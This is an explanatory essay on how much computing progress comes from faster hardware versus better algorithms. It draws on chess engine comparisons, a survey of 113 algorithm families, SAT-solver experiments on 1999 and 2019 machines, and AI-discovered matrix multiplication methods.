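# Compute and algorithms in chess, SAT solving and factoring: whether progress follows the same pattern, and what it says about AI

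## Progress from faster computers and progress from better methods

Computers get better at a task in two ways. Machines become faster and cheaper, so a program can carry out more operations in the same time, and programmers find methods that reach the same answer in fewer operations. Most long records of computer performance mix the two. A chess program from 2020 beats one from 1995, but it also runs on a far faster machine, so the match score alone does not show how much of the improvement came from better methods.

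People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) want to distinguish progress due to faster computers from progress due to better methods, because one may continue without the other. Chips could become scarce while research on methods goes on. Or AI systems could take over much of that research before anyone builds more chip factories, and progress would then depend on what better methods can do with existing computers. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, a 2013 survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Katja Grace reasoned that once intelligence runs as software, it may improve as quickly as the underlying algorithms can, so the history of existing algorithms is worth studying. She wanted to know whether algorithms had improved steadily or in jumps, and how much of the improvement came from large insights rather than later tinkering.

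Compute is the number of basic operations available to a program. It increases with faster processors, more processors or more running time. A processor that performs a billion operations a second supplies 100 billion in 100 seconds, and 100 such processors supply the same number in one second.

### Three tasks with long records

A chess engine chooses a move by searching through its possible moves, the opponent's replies and its own replies to those. It scores the positions at the end of each line and picks the move that leads to the best score it can force. With more compute, it can search deeper. Games between engines are used to calculate their Elo ratings, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts their expected score against each other. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, in 1951 Alan Turing published the first program able to play the full game, and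 the Swedish Chess Computer Association's ratings show mostly regular progress from 1984 to 2018.

A SAT solver works on Boolean satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes a logical formula true. For example, "(A or B) and (not A or not B)" is satisfiable because it is true when A is true and B is false. A formula with 100 variables has about 10<sup>30</sup> possible choices, so a useful solver has to rule out huge numbers of them at once. Regular competitions have tested solvers since 2002, and Grace notes that the 2007 contest alone produced 78,507 timings on fixed hardware.

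A factoring program takes a whole number and finds the primes that multiply to give it. For example, 8,051 is 83 times 97. Trying every divisor works for a number that size, but every two extra digits multiply the number of candidates by ten. Progress is usually measured by the length of the largest number that anyone has factored. Grace found that this length grew by about 5.5 digits a year over two decades, while computing power grew ten-thousand-fold. She could not tell how much of the growth in length came from the hardware.

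In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano chose chess for its unusually long history and its clear, consistent measure of performance. Progress in image classification is harder to compare over time because researchers have kept moving to harder sets of pictures, and progress before the 1990s is arguably hard to measure at all. Christiano conceded that chess is "not the most relevant domain to future AI", and SAT solving and factoring aren't studied for their resemblance to future AI systems either.

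### The size of a better method

Let P be some fixed result, such as a chess rating of 2,800 or the factors of a particular number. The old method needs an amount of compute C<sub>old</sub>(P) to reach it, and the new method needs C<sub>new</sub>(P). The algorithmic gain at P is the ratio

$$G(P) = \frac{C_{\text{old}}(P)}{C_{\text{new}}(P)}$$

A gain of 100 means that the new method needs one operation where the old method needed a hundred. A single-paper gain is one that comes entirely from one publication or software release. The gain between two chess engines 25 years apart is usually the product of many smaller gains.

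Grace points out that progress that slows on one scale always speeds up on some other. Machine translation seemed to be slowing when she looked at percentage accuracy, but a point gained near 90% arguably adds much more to a translation program's usefulness than a point gained near 30%. Measuring progress in compute avoids this problem, because the ratio G(P) stays the same whatever scale one uses for P. But one still has to choose P, and the choice can matter a great deal. The invented figures below compare two methods ten years apart.

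| Result P | Compute, old method | Compute, new method | Algorithmic gain | Implied improvement per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5 million | 1 million | 5 | 17% |
| Middling | 1.5 billion | 10 million | 150 | 65% |
| Hard | 500 billion | 100 million | 5,000 | 134% |

All three rows describe the same pair of programs, but the measured improvement from better methods is 17% a year on the easy problem and 134% a year on the hard one. Both figures are correct. A gain like this, which grows with the size of the problem or the compute available, is a scale-dependent gain.

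Scale dependence also makes it hard to say how much progress came from hardware. Suppose the old machine supplies 5 million operations and the new machine 500 million. The old method solves only the easy problem on either machine, because it needs 1.5 billion operations for the middling problem. The new method also solves only the easy problem on the old machine, but on the new machine it solves the hard problem with room to spare. Either change alone only finishes the easy problem sooner, and solving the harder problems requires both.

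In neural networks too, the gain from a better method can depend on the amount of compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) treats an AI model's capability as a straight line in the logarithm of its training compute (the operations used to fit the model to its data), with slope k and intercept b. A method that raises b by an amount d cuts the compute needed by the factor e<sup>d/k</sup> at every level of capability. A method that raises k saves more at higher levels. The appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds an extreme case, in which better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough training compute to exploit them. If compute is held fixed in that model, capability eventually stops rising, however good the research. For language models, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) concludes that the apparent rate of progress "is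 not intrinsic" where gains depend on scale. *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, which summarises that work, reports that the same succession of models can show exponential progress against one baseline and none against another.

### Christiano's two matches

Christiano's worry about chess was of this kind. Programmers design new engines to play at a much higher level than old ones, so a comparison at the modern level credits the new engine with two things at once: it wastes fewer operations, and it suits the machines it runs on. He therefore split progress into three factors:

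1. better software;
2. bigger computers;
3. software that is better adapted to the new, bigger computers.

He thought public information would make it easy to separate the first factor from the second, but that the size of the third would be hard to find. The replies to his post suggest what adaptation involves. Modern engines keep very large tables of positions in memory, and Stockfish, the leading open-source engine, makes especially good use of many processor cores. Neither helps much on a personal computer from 1997, which had one core and little memory.

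To measure the third factor, Christiano proposed two matches between an old engine and a new one, each close to the best of its time. In the first, the old engine runs on old hardware, and the experimenter cuts the new engine's compute until it can only just win. In the second, the new engine runs on new hardware, and the experimenter raises the old engine's compute until it wins. In his hypothetical example, the new engine wins the first match with 1% of the old hardware's compute, while the old engine needs 10,000 times the new hardware's compute to compete in the second.

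Those are algorithmic gains of 100 and 10,000, measured at two values of P. The gain of 100 reflects better software on the task programmers built the old engine for. The gain of 10,000 also includes adaptation to bigger machines, which accounts for the remaining factor of 100. In orders of magnitude (factors of ten), half of the apparent progress in software would then be unavailable to anyone who still had the old computers. Christiano expected most published rates to fall between the two numbers and to vary with the hardware used for the test.

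The first number is the relevant one for forecasting what a huge research effort could achieve on a fixed stock of chips, but it is probably too low. Christiano noted that it understates progress to the extent that people stopped working on small machines, and few programmers in 2021 were trying to get the best chess out of a 1995 computer. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* similarly raises the possibility that AI researchers have found methods that favour large scale because compute kept growing, and would find methods suited to small training runs if that growth stopped.

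The details of the proposal show that the comparison can go wrong in many ways. Christiano's default for the old side was the version of Fritz that won the 1995 world computer chess championship, with the hardware and time limits of that event. For the new side he suggested the Stockfish that won Season 20 of the Top Chess Engine Championship, though any modern engine that runs well on tiny computers would also do for the first match. The experimenter should match memory as well as operations. Opening books (stored first moves) and endgame tables (solved final positions) should be left out if building them took more compute than the old programmers had available, since otherwise the work of large computers would be counted as human ingenuity.

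Neural networks make that last problem much worse. One reply gave the example of KataGo, an open-source program for the board game Go, which reaches a strong amateur rank on a single processor core with almost no search. Old Go programs cannot reach that rank even on large computing clusters. But nobody could plausibly have trained such a network on the hardware of twenty years earlier, so a comparison that counts only the operations used during play credits the method with gains that also depended on a great deal of compute used in training.

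Christiano offered prizes of $1,000 to $10,000 for running the experiment or something close to it. A forum user named hippke had already done half of it in *Measuring hardware overhang*, running a modern engine at the speeds of older computers and finding that its advantage narrowed only on very slow machines. The other half, running the old engine on new hardware, still had to be done.

### The objection that chess is a biased sample

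One commenter thought the experiment would reveal little about AI even if someone ran it perfectly. "An unusually long history implies unusually slow progress", the commenter wrote, because if people can still measure improvement on a problem after seventy years, no one has solved it. On this view, choosing domains with long histories also selects for steady progress, since a domain with one huge breakthrough would never have produced such a smooth curve. The commenter said chess programs improved through more compute and a slow build-up of narrow tricks, such as compact ways to store a position and better scoring of the board, without any fundamental insight.

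The commenter added that other problems have gone differently. For some, people basically knew the method from the early days of computing, and nearly all later improvement came from hardware. For others, "one paper reduces the compute requirements by 20 orders of magnitude", or takes computers from complete failure to easy success. A reduction of 20 orders of magnitude would cut a calculation from three trillion years to one second on the same machine. The commenter named no problem where this happened.

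The objection relies on a scale that runs from compute-limited to algorithm-limited domains. In compute-limited domains, results improve mainly as people apply more compute to much the same methods. In algorithm-limited domains, more compute helps little until someone finds a new method. Factoring by trial division is an example of an algorithm-limited domain, since a machine ten thousand times as fast can handle numbers only eight digits longer. Most real domains fall somewhere in between, and a new method may move a domain along the scale. The commenter demanded that anyone who wants to learn about transformative AI from chess, meaning AI that would change society as much as an industrial revolution, first give a reason to place it near chess on this scale. The fact that chess is easy to measure is not such a reason.

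Grace had considered selection bias eight years earlier and worried more about the opposite error, that estimates of progress would be too high. People may write reports mostly about the problems that improved fastest, and whatever is easy to measure may improve faster than the vaguer qualities that matter more. She advised treating many such estimates as optimistic. So even if chess is a biased sample, we do not yet know whether it overstates or understates progress in general.

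Christiano agreed that board games are among the problems where there was an obvious first thing to try, so work on them started early, and he thought the same was true of SAT solving and factoring. But he knew of very few breakthroughs of that size on problems that people already cared about, and he asked the commenter for examples. In the cases that he could think of, the breakthrough came before the problem mattered. He described machine learning as "a slow accumulation of little tricks", which he thought made chess a fair comparison unless future AI is quite different. He was comfortable predicting that AI able to help with research would develop more like chess, SAT solving, image classification or factoring than like multiplication. To address the doubt about chess, he suggested looking at more domains, and said that he would happily offer similar bounties for factoring and for testing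 whether a number is prime.

They differ on two questions that can be tested against evidence: how often a single paper delivers an enormous gain on a problem people already care about, and whether compute and methods contribute in similar proportions across domains.

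## How large a single algorithmic gain can be: theory and a survey of 113 problem families

A single paper can produce a gain of 20 orders of magnitude, depending on how fast the computation needed by the old and new methods increases with the size of the problem. For some pairs of methods, the ratio between the two amounts has no upper limit as the problem grows.

### Running time and input size

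An algorithm's running time is the number of basic operations it carries out on an input of size n, such as a list of n names to sort. Some inputs of the same size take longer than others, and computer scientists usually count the operations for the worst case. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, give the example of putting 1,000 filenames in alphabetical order, which might take 0.5(n<sup>2</sup> + n) operations. That comes to 500,500, and the n<sup>2</sup> term supplies all but 500 of them. Theorists drop the smaller term and the constant 0.5 and write O(n<sup>2</sup>), meaning that the number of operations never exceeds some constant times n<sup>2</sup>. This is the asymptotic running time, and it describes only the rate of growth. In this example, doubling the number of filenames roughly quadruples the number of operations.

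The Fourier transform shows what a better growth rate is worth. It takes n samples of a signal, such as a sound recording, and finds the strength of n frequencies in it. The direct method multiplies every sample by a factor for every frequency, which takes about n<sup>2</sup> steps. In 1965 James Cooley and John Tukey published the fast Fourier transform, which divides the samples into the even-numbered and the odd-numbered ones, transforms each half separately, and combines the two results in about n steps. It treats each half the same way, and then each quarter, until only single samples are left. One can halve n about log<sub>2</sub> n times, and each round of combining costs about n steps in total, so the whole calculation takes about n log<sub>2</sub> n. The algorithmic gain is

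$$G(n) = \frac{n^2}{n \log_2 n} = \frac{n}{\log_2 n}$$

| Samples n | Direct method | Fast Fourier transform | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 10<sup>6</sup> | 10<sup>4</sup> | 100 |
| 1 million | 10<sup>12</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>7</sup> | 50,000 |
| 1 billion | 10<sup>18</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>10</sup> | 33 million |

The gain grows with the size of the problem. Large computers in 1965 could hold some tens of thousands of numbers in memory, so their users saw gains in the hundreds. The factor of 50,000 came later, when machines could hold a million samples, and required no improvement to the method.

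The gain from any improvement in the exponent grows with n. Replacing n<sup>a</sup> by n<sup>b</sup> gives a gain of n<sup>a−b</sup>, so a small improvement from n<sup>2.9</sup> to n<sup>2.8</sup> gives a gain of about 4 times at n = 1 million and about 8 times at n = 1 billion.

### Leaving exponential time

The running times so far are polynomial, or nearly so, meaning they grow no faster than some fixed power of n. For other problems the known methods take exponential time, such as 2<sup>n</sup>, where each additional unit of input multiplies the running time. *How quickly do algorithms improve?* (Gordon, 2021), an article for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), compares this to guessing the combination of a lock. One ten-digit dial has 10 settings and four dials have 10,000, but fifty dials have 10<sup>50</sup>. More compute hardly helps, because with a 2<sup>n</sup> method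 a machine a million times as fast can handle an input only 20 units larger.

Suppose someone then finds a method that takes n<sup>3</sup> steps instead of 2<sup>n</sup>. At n = 10 it saves almost nothing, since 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024 and 10<sup>3</sup> is 1,000. At n = 50 it is faster by a factor of 9 billion. At n = 100 the old method needs about 10<sup>30</sup> steps and the new one needs a million, a gain of 24 orders of magnitude. The gain passes 20 orders of magnitude at n = 86, so the commenter's figure is arithmetically ordinary for a problem that goes from exponential to polynomial time. No machine offers a similar gain. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (Li, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) puts the speed-up from running an algorithm in parallel at around a million, even on a supercomputer.

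This has happened to real problems such as matrix chain multiplication, whose history is traced in Liu's *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds* (2021). A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, and programs often have to multiply a long row of them. The placement of brackets changes the amount of work but not the answer. For example, if A is 6 by 5, B is 5 by 8 and C is 8 by 4, finding ABC takes 432 multiplications of individual numbers when A and B are multiplied first, but 280 when B and C are multiplied first. The problem is to find the order that needs the fewest multiplications before doing any of them, which is useful in compilers and databases.

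Trying every order takes exponential time, and 100 matrices allow about 2 × 10<sup>56</sup> orders. In 1973 Sadashiva Godbole showed how to find the best order in about n<sup>3</sup> steps by dynamic programming, a technique that solves each small piece of a problem once and stores the answer. A chain of 100 matrices contains about 5,000 shorter stretches, and each can be split in fewer than 100 places, so a million steps are more than enough. T. C. Hu and M. T. Shing reduced the number of steps to the order of n log n in 1981. At n = 100, Godbole's method improves on trying every order by about 50 orders of magnitude, and Hu and Shing's improves on Godbole's by about three.

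It is less clear that Godbole's paper deserves credit for all 50, because Richard Bellman had invented dynamic programming as a general technique twenty years earlier. Nobody had ever used the old method to search through 10<sup>56</sup> orders. Christiano had asked for enormous gains on problems that people already cared about, and a brute-force method that someone writes down to define a problem is a poor guide to what people could do before the breakthrough. Algorithms improved even faster for another problem, building the search tree that finds stored items in the fewest steps on average. According to Sherry and Thompson, Donald Knuth took it from exponential to cubic time in 1971, and Hu and Alan Tucker reached n log n in the same year.

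### The survey

A few striking cases can't show how common such gains are. In 2010 the US President's council of science advisers claimed that better algorithms had contributed far more than faster processors in many areas. Sherry and Thompson point out that the council's evidence came from a single example, programs for solving linear equations and constraints. Their own survey aimed to cover the field of algorithms.

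They began with the courses taught at 20 leading computer science departments and picked the 11 subfields that came up most, among them cryptography, databases, robotics and bioinformatics. For each subfield they took one widely used textbook from each decade since the 1960s, where one existed, for a total of 57. They treated all algorithms for the same problem as one family, and included a family if a textbook author thought it important enough to discuss and at least one research paper addressed it. They used 1,137 research papers to help reconstruct the history of 113 families, which have about eight algorithms each. The first algorithm found took exponential time or longer in 31% of the families, polynomial time of n<sup>2</sup> or worse in 50%, and n log n or better in 19%.

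An algorithm counted as an improvement only if it lowered the worst-case asymptotic running time of its family. That left 276 algorithms, of which 113 were the first in their family and 163 were improvements, or 1.44 improvements per family. For a chosen n, the yearly rate of improvement was

$$\left(\frac{\text{operations of the first algorithm at } n}{\text{operations of the best algorithm at } n}\right)^{1/t} - 1$$

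where t is the number of years, counted from 1940 at the earliest so that methods from ancient Greece did not drag the average to zero. Sherry and Thompson compared these rates with the growth in processor speed from 1978 to 2017 on a standard benchmark, SPECInt. They gave no credit for moving from one exponential running time to another. At n = 1 billion, an improvement from 2<sup>2n</sup> to 2<sup>n</sup> is a ratio with about 300 million digits, but no computer could run either method.

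The maximum subarray problem shows how the scoring works. The task is to find the stretch of a list of numbers with the largest sum. Ulf Grenander posed it in 1977 with a solution that took n<sup>3</sup> steps, and soon found one that took n<sup>2</sup>. Michael Shamos reduced that to n log n, and in 1982 Joseph Kadane found one that took n. For a list of a million numbers, the three improvements cut the running time by factors of a million, 50,000 and 20, or 10<sup>12</sup> in total over five years. Nobody has improved the running time since, because any method has to read the list.

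| Input size n | Families that improved faster than hardware | Improvement per year, median family |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

In the median family, algorithmic progress overtakes hardware progress only at n = 1.06 trillion. But the median describes few families well, since most fall into two clusters. Just under half show little or no improvement even at large n. Another 14%, the families with an exponential speed-up, improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, or more than elevenfold. Moving from 2<sup>n</sup> to n<sup>3</sup> at n = 1,000, for example, is a gain of a factor of about 10<sup>292</sup>, or more than 4,000-fold a year when spread over 80 years.

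The results barely depend on the exact list of families. *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, an earlier draft by Sherry and Thompson, covered 128 families. They found that 13% were in the fastest cluster and 45% had improved faster than hardware at n = 1 billion.

So the commenter was right that problems differ enormously. For many, the first known method is still about the best, and later progress had to come from hardware or from giving up exact answers. For about one in seven, better algorithms contributed more than hardware could. Processors also improved smoothly, while Gordon describes the gains from algorithms as "usually large but infrequent". At 1.44 improvements per family over several decades, nearly every year passes without one.

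### How often one paper delivers an enormous gain

About 16 of the 113 families (14 per cent) moved out of exponential time. If each did so through a single paper, about one in ten of the survey's 163 improvements was an enormous single-paper gain. Such papers would make up about one in 70 of the 1,137 that Sherry and Thompson consulted, and would have appeared about once every five years between 1940 and 2019 across all 113 problems.

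These rates are probably too high for algorithm research in general, because the 1,137 papers concern textbook problems and most papers on algorithms address more obscure ones. A footnote to the survey also gives 7% as the share of families that went from exponential to polynomial time, which is half the size of the fastest cluster. With that figure, about one improvement in twenty was enormous.

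Gains within polynomial time can also be very large when n is large. Moving from n<sup>2</sup> to n cuts the work by a factor of a million when there are a million items. Sherry and Thompson put the probability of that move at 0.5% a year for a problem with an n<sup>2</sup> method. The probability of moving from n<sup>3</sup> to n<sup>2</sup> was 1.55% a year. Improvements of all sizes have become rarer. In the 1970s, 34% of the known families improved, and according to Liu only 7% did in the 2010s.

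This evidence doesn't refute Christiano's doubt about enormous breakthroughs on problems that already mattered, because the survey doesn't record how much people cared about each problem. It measures each family against its first algorithm, which was often brute force, so part of the fastest cluster must consist of problems like the search tree, where a good method followed soon after anyone looked for one. The fast Fourier transform comes closer to meeting his challenge, since scientists had been computing Fourier transforms long before 1965. But at the sizes they could then run, it gained them two or three orders of magnitude rather than twenty.

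### What the operation counts leave out

Worst-case counts can miss most of the progress on a problem. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a set of stops, and every known exact method takes exponential time in the worst case. Yet Li and colleagues cite an exact solution for 85,900 stops. It took 136 years of processor time, spread over many machines, and needed analysis specific to that set of stops. One could not tell from a count of 2<sup>85,900</sup> that this was possible, and the survey's scoring leaves out the work behind it. The same problem applies to SAT solvers, whose worst case is still exponential, and to alpha-beta search, which lets a chess program skip many positions but still takes time exponential in the depth of search. Algorithms for some families in the survey's stagnant half may well have improved a great deal in practice.

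People can also escape exponential time by accepting a slightly worse answer. Li and colleagues, from Thompson's group at MIT, studied how much this helps across 118 problems. For the travelling salesman problem, an n<sup>3</sup> method finds a trip at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest, and can handle 100,000 stops in minutes. Of the problems that have no known polynomial exact method, and probably can't have one, between a quarter and a third have a polynomial approximation. But 85–90% of all 118 problems had no noticeable speed-up at any size or error tested, while several sped up by more than 1,000% a year, and very few fell in between. These speed-ups aren't algorithmic gains in the strict sense, because the result P is no longer the same.

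Neural networks also produce approximate answers. Li and colleagues argue that if textbook problems resemble the tasks people want solved, many functions that AI systems learn will come without any guarantee of accuracy. This is a reasonable warning about reliability, but it is weaker evidence about performance on typical inputs, where programs can far exceed their guarantees, as the 85,900-stop trip shows.

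The measured gains were nearly identical with and without constant factors in the 65% of families where Sherry and Thompson could count the steps of both the first and last algorithms. Only 11% of the papers reported a full count, so they worked out the rest where they could from the published descriptions. Ignoring constants would overstate the gain if a new method had a better exponent but did a hundred times as much work at each step. In families that had left exponential time, however, the constants had fallen by 28% on average. Sherry and Thompson caution that the unmeasured families may be different, since complicated algorithms tend to have larger constants and are harder to count.

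Sherry and Thompson's main exception is matrix multiplication. In 1990, Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd published a method with a much better exponent than any in use, and researchers have refined it ever since. To Sherry and Thompson's knowledge, nobody had implemented any of these methods, because their constants are so large that they would be faster only on matrices far larger than anyone multiplies. The methods still count as progress in a survey that compares exponents.

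An operation count also leaves out memory, and a processor often spends more time waiting for data than calculating. Rome, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?*, repeated the survey for memory use, with five more families. Nearly 80% of the families had seen no asymptotic improvement in memory use since their first algorithm. In 17% of families no single algorithm is best for both time and memory, so a programmer has to trade one for the other. Part of the gain in operations may therefore disappear on a real machine.

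The choice of textbook problems could bias the results in either direction. A textbook author may include a problem because it has an elegant fast solution, which would make enormous gains look more common than they are. Liu adds that textbook problems have had more study than most, so less may remain to be found. The data may also miss good methods that companies kept to themselves, since Thompson said in an interview for Stack Overflow's *Forget Moore's Law. Algorithms drive technology forward* (2021) that an algorithm had to become public to be included. The survey also excludes every problem without an exactly defined answer, such as finding the edges of objects in a picture, and this rules out most of what neural networks do.

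### Lower bounds

For some problems, mathematicians can prove that no algorithm will beat a certain running time. This lower bound limits how much faster any future algorithm can be.

Sorting has the best-known example. There are n! (n factorial, or 1 × 2 × … × n) orders for n items, and a sorting program has to determine which one it was given. Each comparison of two items has two outcomes, so at best it rules out half of the remaining orders. The program therefore needs at least log<sub>2</sub>(n!) comparisons, which grows like n log n. For a million items this is about 18.5 million. Merge sort, which repeatedly splits a list, sorts the parts and merges them, needs at most about 19 million, so no method that works by comparing items can reduce that number by more than about 2.5%.

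The proof covers only methods that compare items. Counting sort instead tallies how often each value occurs, which takes about 4n steps and works on whole numbers from a limited range. A lower bound holds under stated rules, and changing those rules sometimes allows a faster algorithm.

Liu collected the best lower bounds for Sherry and Thompson's 113 families. In 64% of them, the best known algorithm already has the best possible growth rate, and in another 15% the remaining gap is small. Only four families have a gap wide enough to allow another exponential speed-up. This may explain much of the slowdown since the 1970s and some of the stagnant half. Edit distance, the number of single-letter changes that turn one word into another, has had an n<sup>2</sup> method since 1968. In 2015 two teams independently showed that no method has a substantially better exponent if a widely believed assumption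 about SAT is true.

About 15% of Liu's lower bounds depend on unproven assumptions like this one. The most important is that P ≠ NP, which implies that for some problems a computer can check an answer in polynomial time but can't find one that fast. Liu counts the hardest of these problems, including the travelling salesman problem, as already optimal. If the assumption were false, some of the largest gains in history might still be ahead. For factoring, Liu lists only the trivial lower bound, the time it takes to read the number. The sieve methods behind modern factoring records need far more than polynomial time, so no known proof rules out an enormous gain from a single paper.

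A proven bound limits only the growth rate in the worst case. A program with an optimal growth rate can still become ten times as fast through smaller constants, better use of memory, or techniques that exploit whatever makes real inputs easy.

### Operation counts that AI systems have lowered

Since 2022, AI systems have themselves lowered some operation counts, most visibly in matrix multiplication. The ordinary way to multiply two n-by-n matrices takes n<sup>3</sup> multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Splitting large matrices into four blocks each and applying his method to the blocks, then to the blocks within those, and so on, lowers the exponent from 3 to about 2.807. The exponent can't go below 2, because just writing down the answer takes about n<sup>2</sup> steps, as Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough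 Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024) explains.

Applying Strassen's trick twice multiplies two 4-by-4 matrices with 49 multiplications. Google DeepMind (2022) announced that its AlphaTensor system had reduced this to 47 in a number system containing only 0 and 1. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve, which improves computer programs by generating and testing many variations, had found a method with 48 multiplications that works for complex numbers. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve tried 54 matrix sizes, matched the best known count in 38 and improved on it in 14.

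Going from 49 multiplications to 48 saves 2%. The saving compounds with each fourfold increase in the number of rows, so it reaches about 19% for a matrix with a million rows. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (Dumas, Pernet and colleagues, 2026) also counts additions. An early version of the 48-multiplication method for ordinary numbers needed about 10.84n<sup>2.7925</sup> operations in total, against 6n<sup>2.8074</sup> for Winograd's refinement of Strassen's method. With those constants, the new method needs fewer operations only for matrices with more than about 10<sup>17</sup> rows, which no computer could store.

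Dumas and colleagues then reduced the number of additions. Their best version, which first converts the matrices into a more convenient form, takes about 5.67n<sup>2.7925</sup> operations, compared with 5n<sup>2.8074</sup> for the best comparable version of Strassen's method. The new method now breaks even with Strassen's at about 4,500 rows. At a million rows it needs about 8% fewer operations, before counting the conversion and other lower-order terms. The AI system found the better exponent, but bringing the break-even point down to a size people use took further work on the constants.

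AI has also helped to lower the theoretical exponent. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026) reduced the best proven value from 2.371339 to 2.371177. The proof requires solving a large optimisation problem. About 60% of the improvement came from running a version with 7 million adjustable numbers, where earlier researchers had handled about 25,000. The rest came from AlphaEvolve, which refined the optimisation program. If the constants stayed the same, the new exponent would reduce the number of operations on matrices with a million rows by about 0.2%. However, the result relies on the line of methods that Coppersmith and Winograd began, which are impractical because of their constants.

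## SAT solvers: old and new programs on old and new machines

Worst-case operation counts miss most of the progress in SAT solving, so measuring it requires running the programs. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) did this in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, a year before Christiano proposed his chess matches. They ran a swap experiment, testing solvers from around 2000 on a new computer and new solvers on a computer from 1999.

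### Guessing and backtracking

Solvers take a formula as a list of clauses. A clause joins variables, some of them negated, with "or", and a solution has to make every clause true. Here is a small formula with four variables:

1. A or B
2. not A or not C or D
3. not A or not C or not D
4. not A or C or D
5. not A or C or not D

The leading method in the early 1990s was DPLL, named after Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam, George Logemann and Donald Loveland, who developed it around 1960. A DPLL solver guesses a value for one variable, then looks for clauses in which all but one option has failed. The remaining option must be true, which may force the values of other variables. This step is called unit propagation. If every option in a clause has failed, the solver has reached a conflict, and it goes back to the latest guess it has not yet reversed and reverses it.

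Suppose the solver guesses in alphabetical order and tries "true" first. It sets A, B and C to true. Clause 2 then forces D to be true, which breaks clause 3. The solver changes C to false, clause 4 forces D to be true, and this breaks clause 5. Both values of C have failed, so the solver goes back to B, changes it to false, and runs into the same two conflicts. It then changes A to false. Clause 1 now forces B to be true, and all five clauses hold.

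The solver hit four conflicts, none of which involved B. With 20 irrelevant variables in place of B, it would try every combination of their values before reconsidering A, and hit about two million conflicts.

### Learning from conflicts

Conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL) adds an analysis of each conflict. After the first conflict, the solver works backwards from clause 3, which failed because A, C and D were all true. D was true only because A and C had forced it through clause 2, so A and C can't both be true, whatever the value of B. The solver adds this fact to the formula as clause 6, "not A or not C".

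The solver then jumps back past B to the guess about A, the earliest point at which clause 6 forces anything. With A true, clause 6 makes C false, clause 4 makes D true, and clause 5 fails. This time the failure follows from A alone, so the solver adds clause 7, "not A". It sets A to false for good, and clause 1 then makes B true.

That took two conflicts, and it would still take two with 20 irrelevant variables. With k such variables, clause learning reduces the number of conflicts by a factor of 2<sup>k</sup>, which passes 20 orders of magnitude at k = 67. Anyone can therefore construct formulas with a gain as large as Christiano's commenter had in mind, but only experiments can show how large the gain is on formulas that people want to solve.

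João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah introduced clause learning in 1996 with a solver called Grasp, which also jumped back past irrelevant guesses. Before each guess, Grasp recalculated which value would satisfy the most clauses, which was slow. In 2001 a solver called Chaff made the routine work much faster. It watches only two options in each clause and ignores the clause until one of them fails, since a clause with two open options can't force anything. It also picks variables by a running score that is quick to update and favours those in recently learned clauses. Later solvers have kept this design and added to it, for example by simplifying the formula before the search starts.

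### The time-leap experiment

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider chose three old solvers and three new ones. Their old computer had a Pentium III processor from 1999 running at 467 megahertz, and their new one had a Xeon processor bought in 2019 and run at 3,000 megahertz. Each solver had 900 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 formulas. All six were sequential programs, so they could not use the newer machine's extra cores.

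Suitable solvers and formulas were hard to find. The source code for Siege, an old solver, seemed to be lost and its author had retired, so the experimenters ran a surviving compiled copy. They rejected a well-known collection of formulas from the early 1990s because a modern solver solved almost every formula in it in under a second. Many recent competition formulas were too large for the old machine. The experimenters settled on a set that other researchers had sampled from contests in 2009 and 2012 to cover a range of difficulty.

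| Solver | Solved on the 1999 machine | Solved on the 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001), a version of Chaff | 48 | 71 |
| Siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| At least one of the three old solvers | 87 | 124 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat (2019) | 77 | 195 |
| At least one of the three new solvers | 124 | 198 |

The best old solver on the old machine solved 73 formulas. Replacing only the solver raised this to 106, a gain of 33, and replacing only the machine raised it to 93, a gain of 20. The best new solver on the new machine solved 195, a gain of 122. This is 69 more than the two separate gains combined, so 69 of the additional formulas required both changes.

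Other ways of scoring give the same pattern. For the average solver, the separate gains are 41 and 27 and the joint gain is 138. If a formula counts as solved when at least one of the three solvers solves it, new software and new hardware each add 37, and together they add 111, leaving only two formulas unsolved. Fichte and colleagues concluded that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware. But to split the gain into percentages, one has to assign those 69 formulas to software or hardware, and the data don't show how.

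The table also shows signs of what Christiano called adaptation to bigger computers. Among the new solvers, MapleSat ranks first and Glucose last on the 2019 machine, and the whole order is reversed on the 1999 machine. MapleSat, the winner of the 2019 contest, solves 119 more formulas than Grasp on the new machine but only four more on the old one. Fichte and colleagues had no firm explanation, but they suspected advanced data structures and heavy tuning for modern hardware. They decided against inviting others to repeat the contest, because developers would then tune modern solvers for the old machine and distort the comparison. That tuning would have suited Christiano's first match, and without it the figure of 106 is probably too low.

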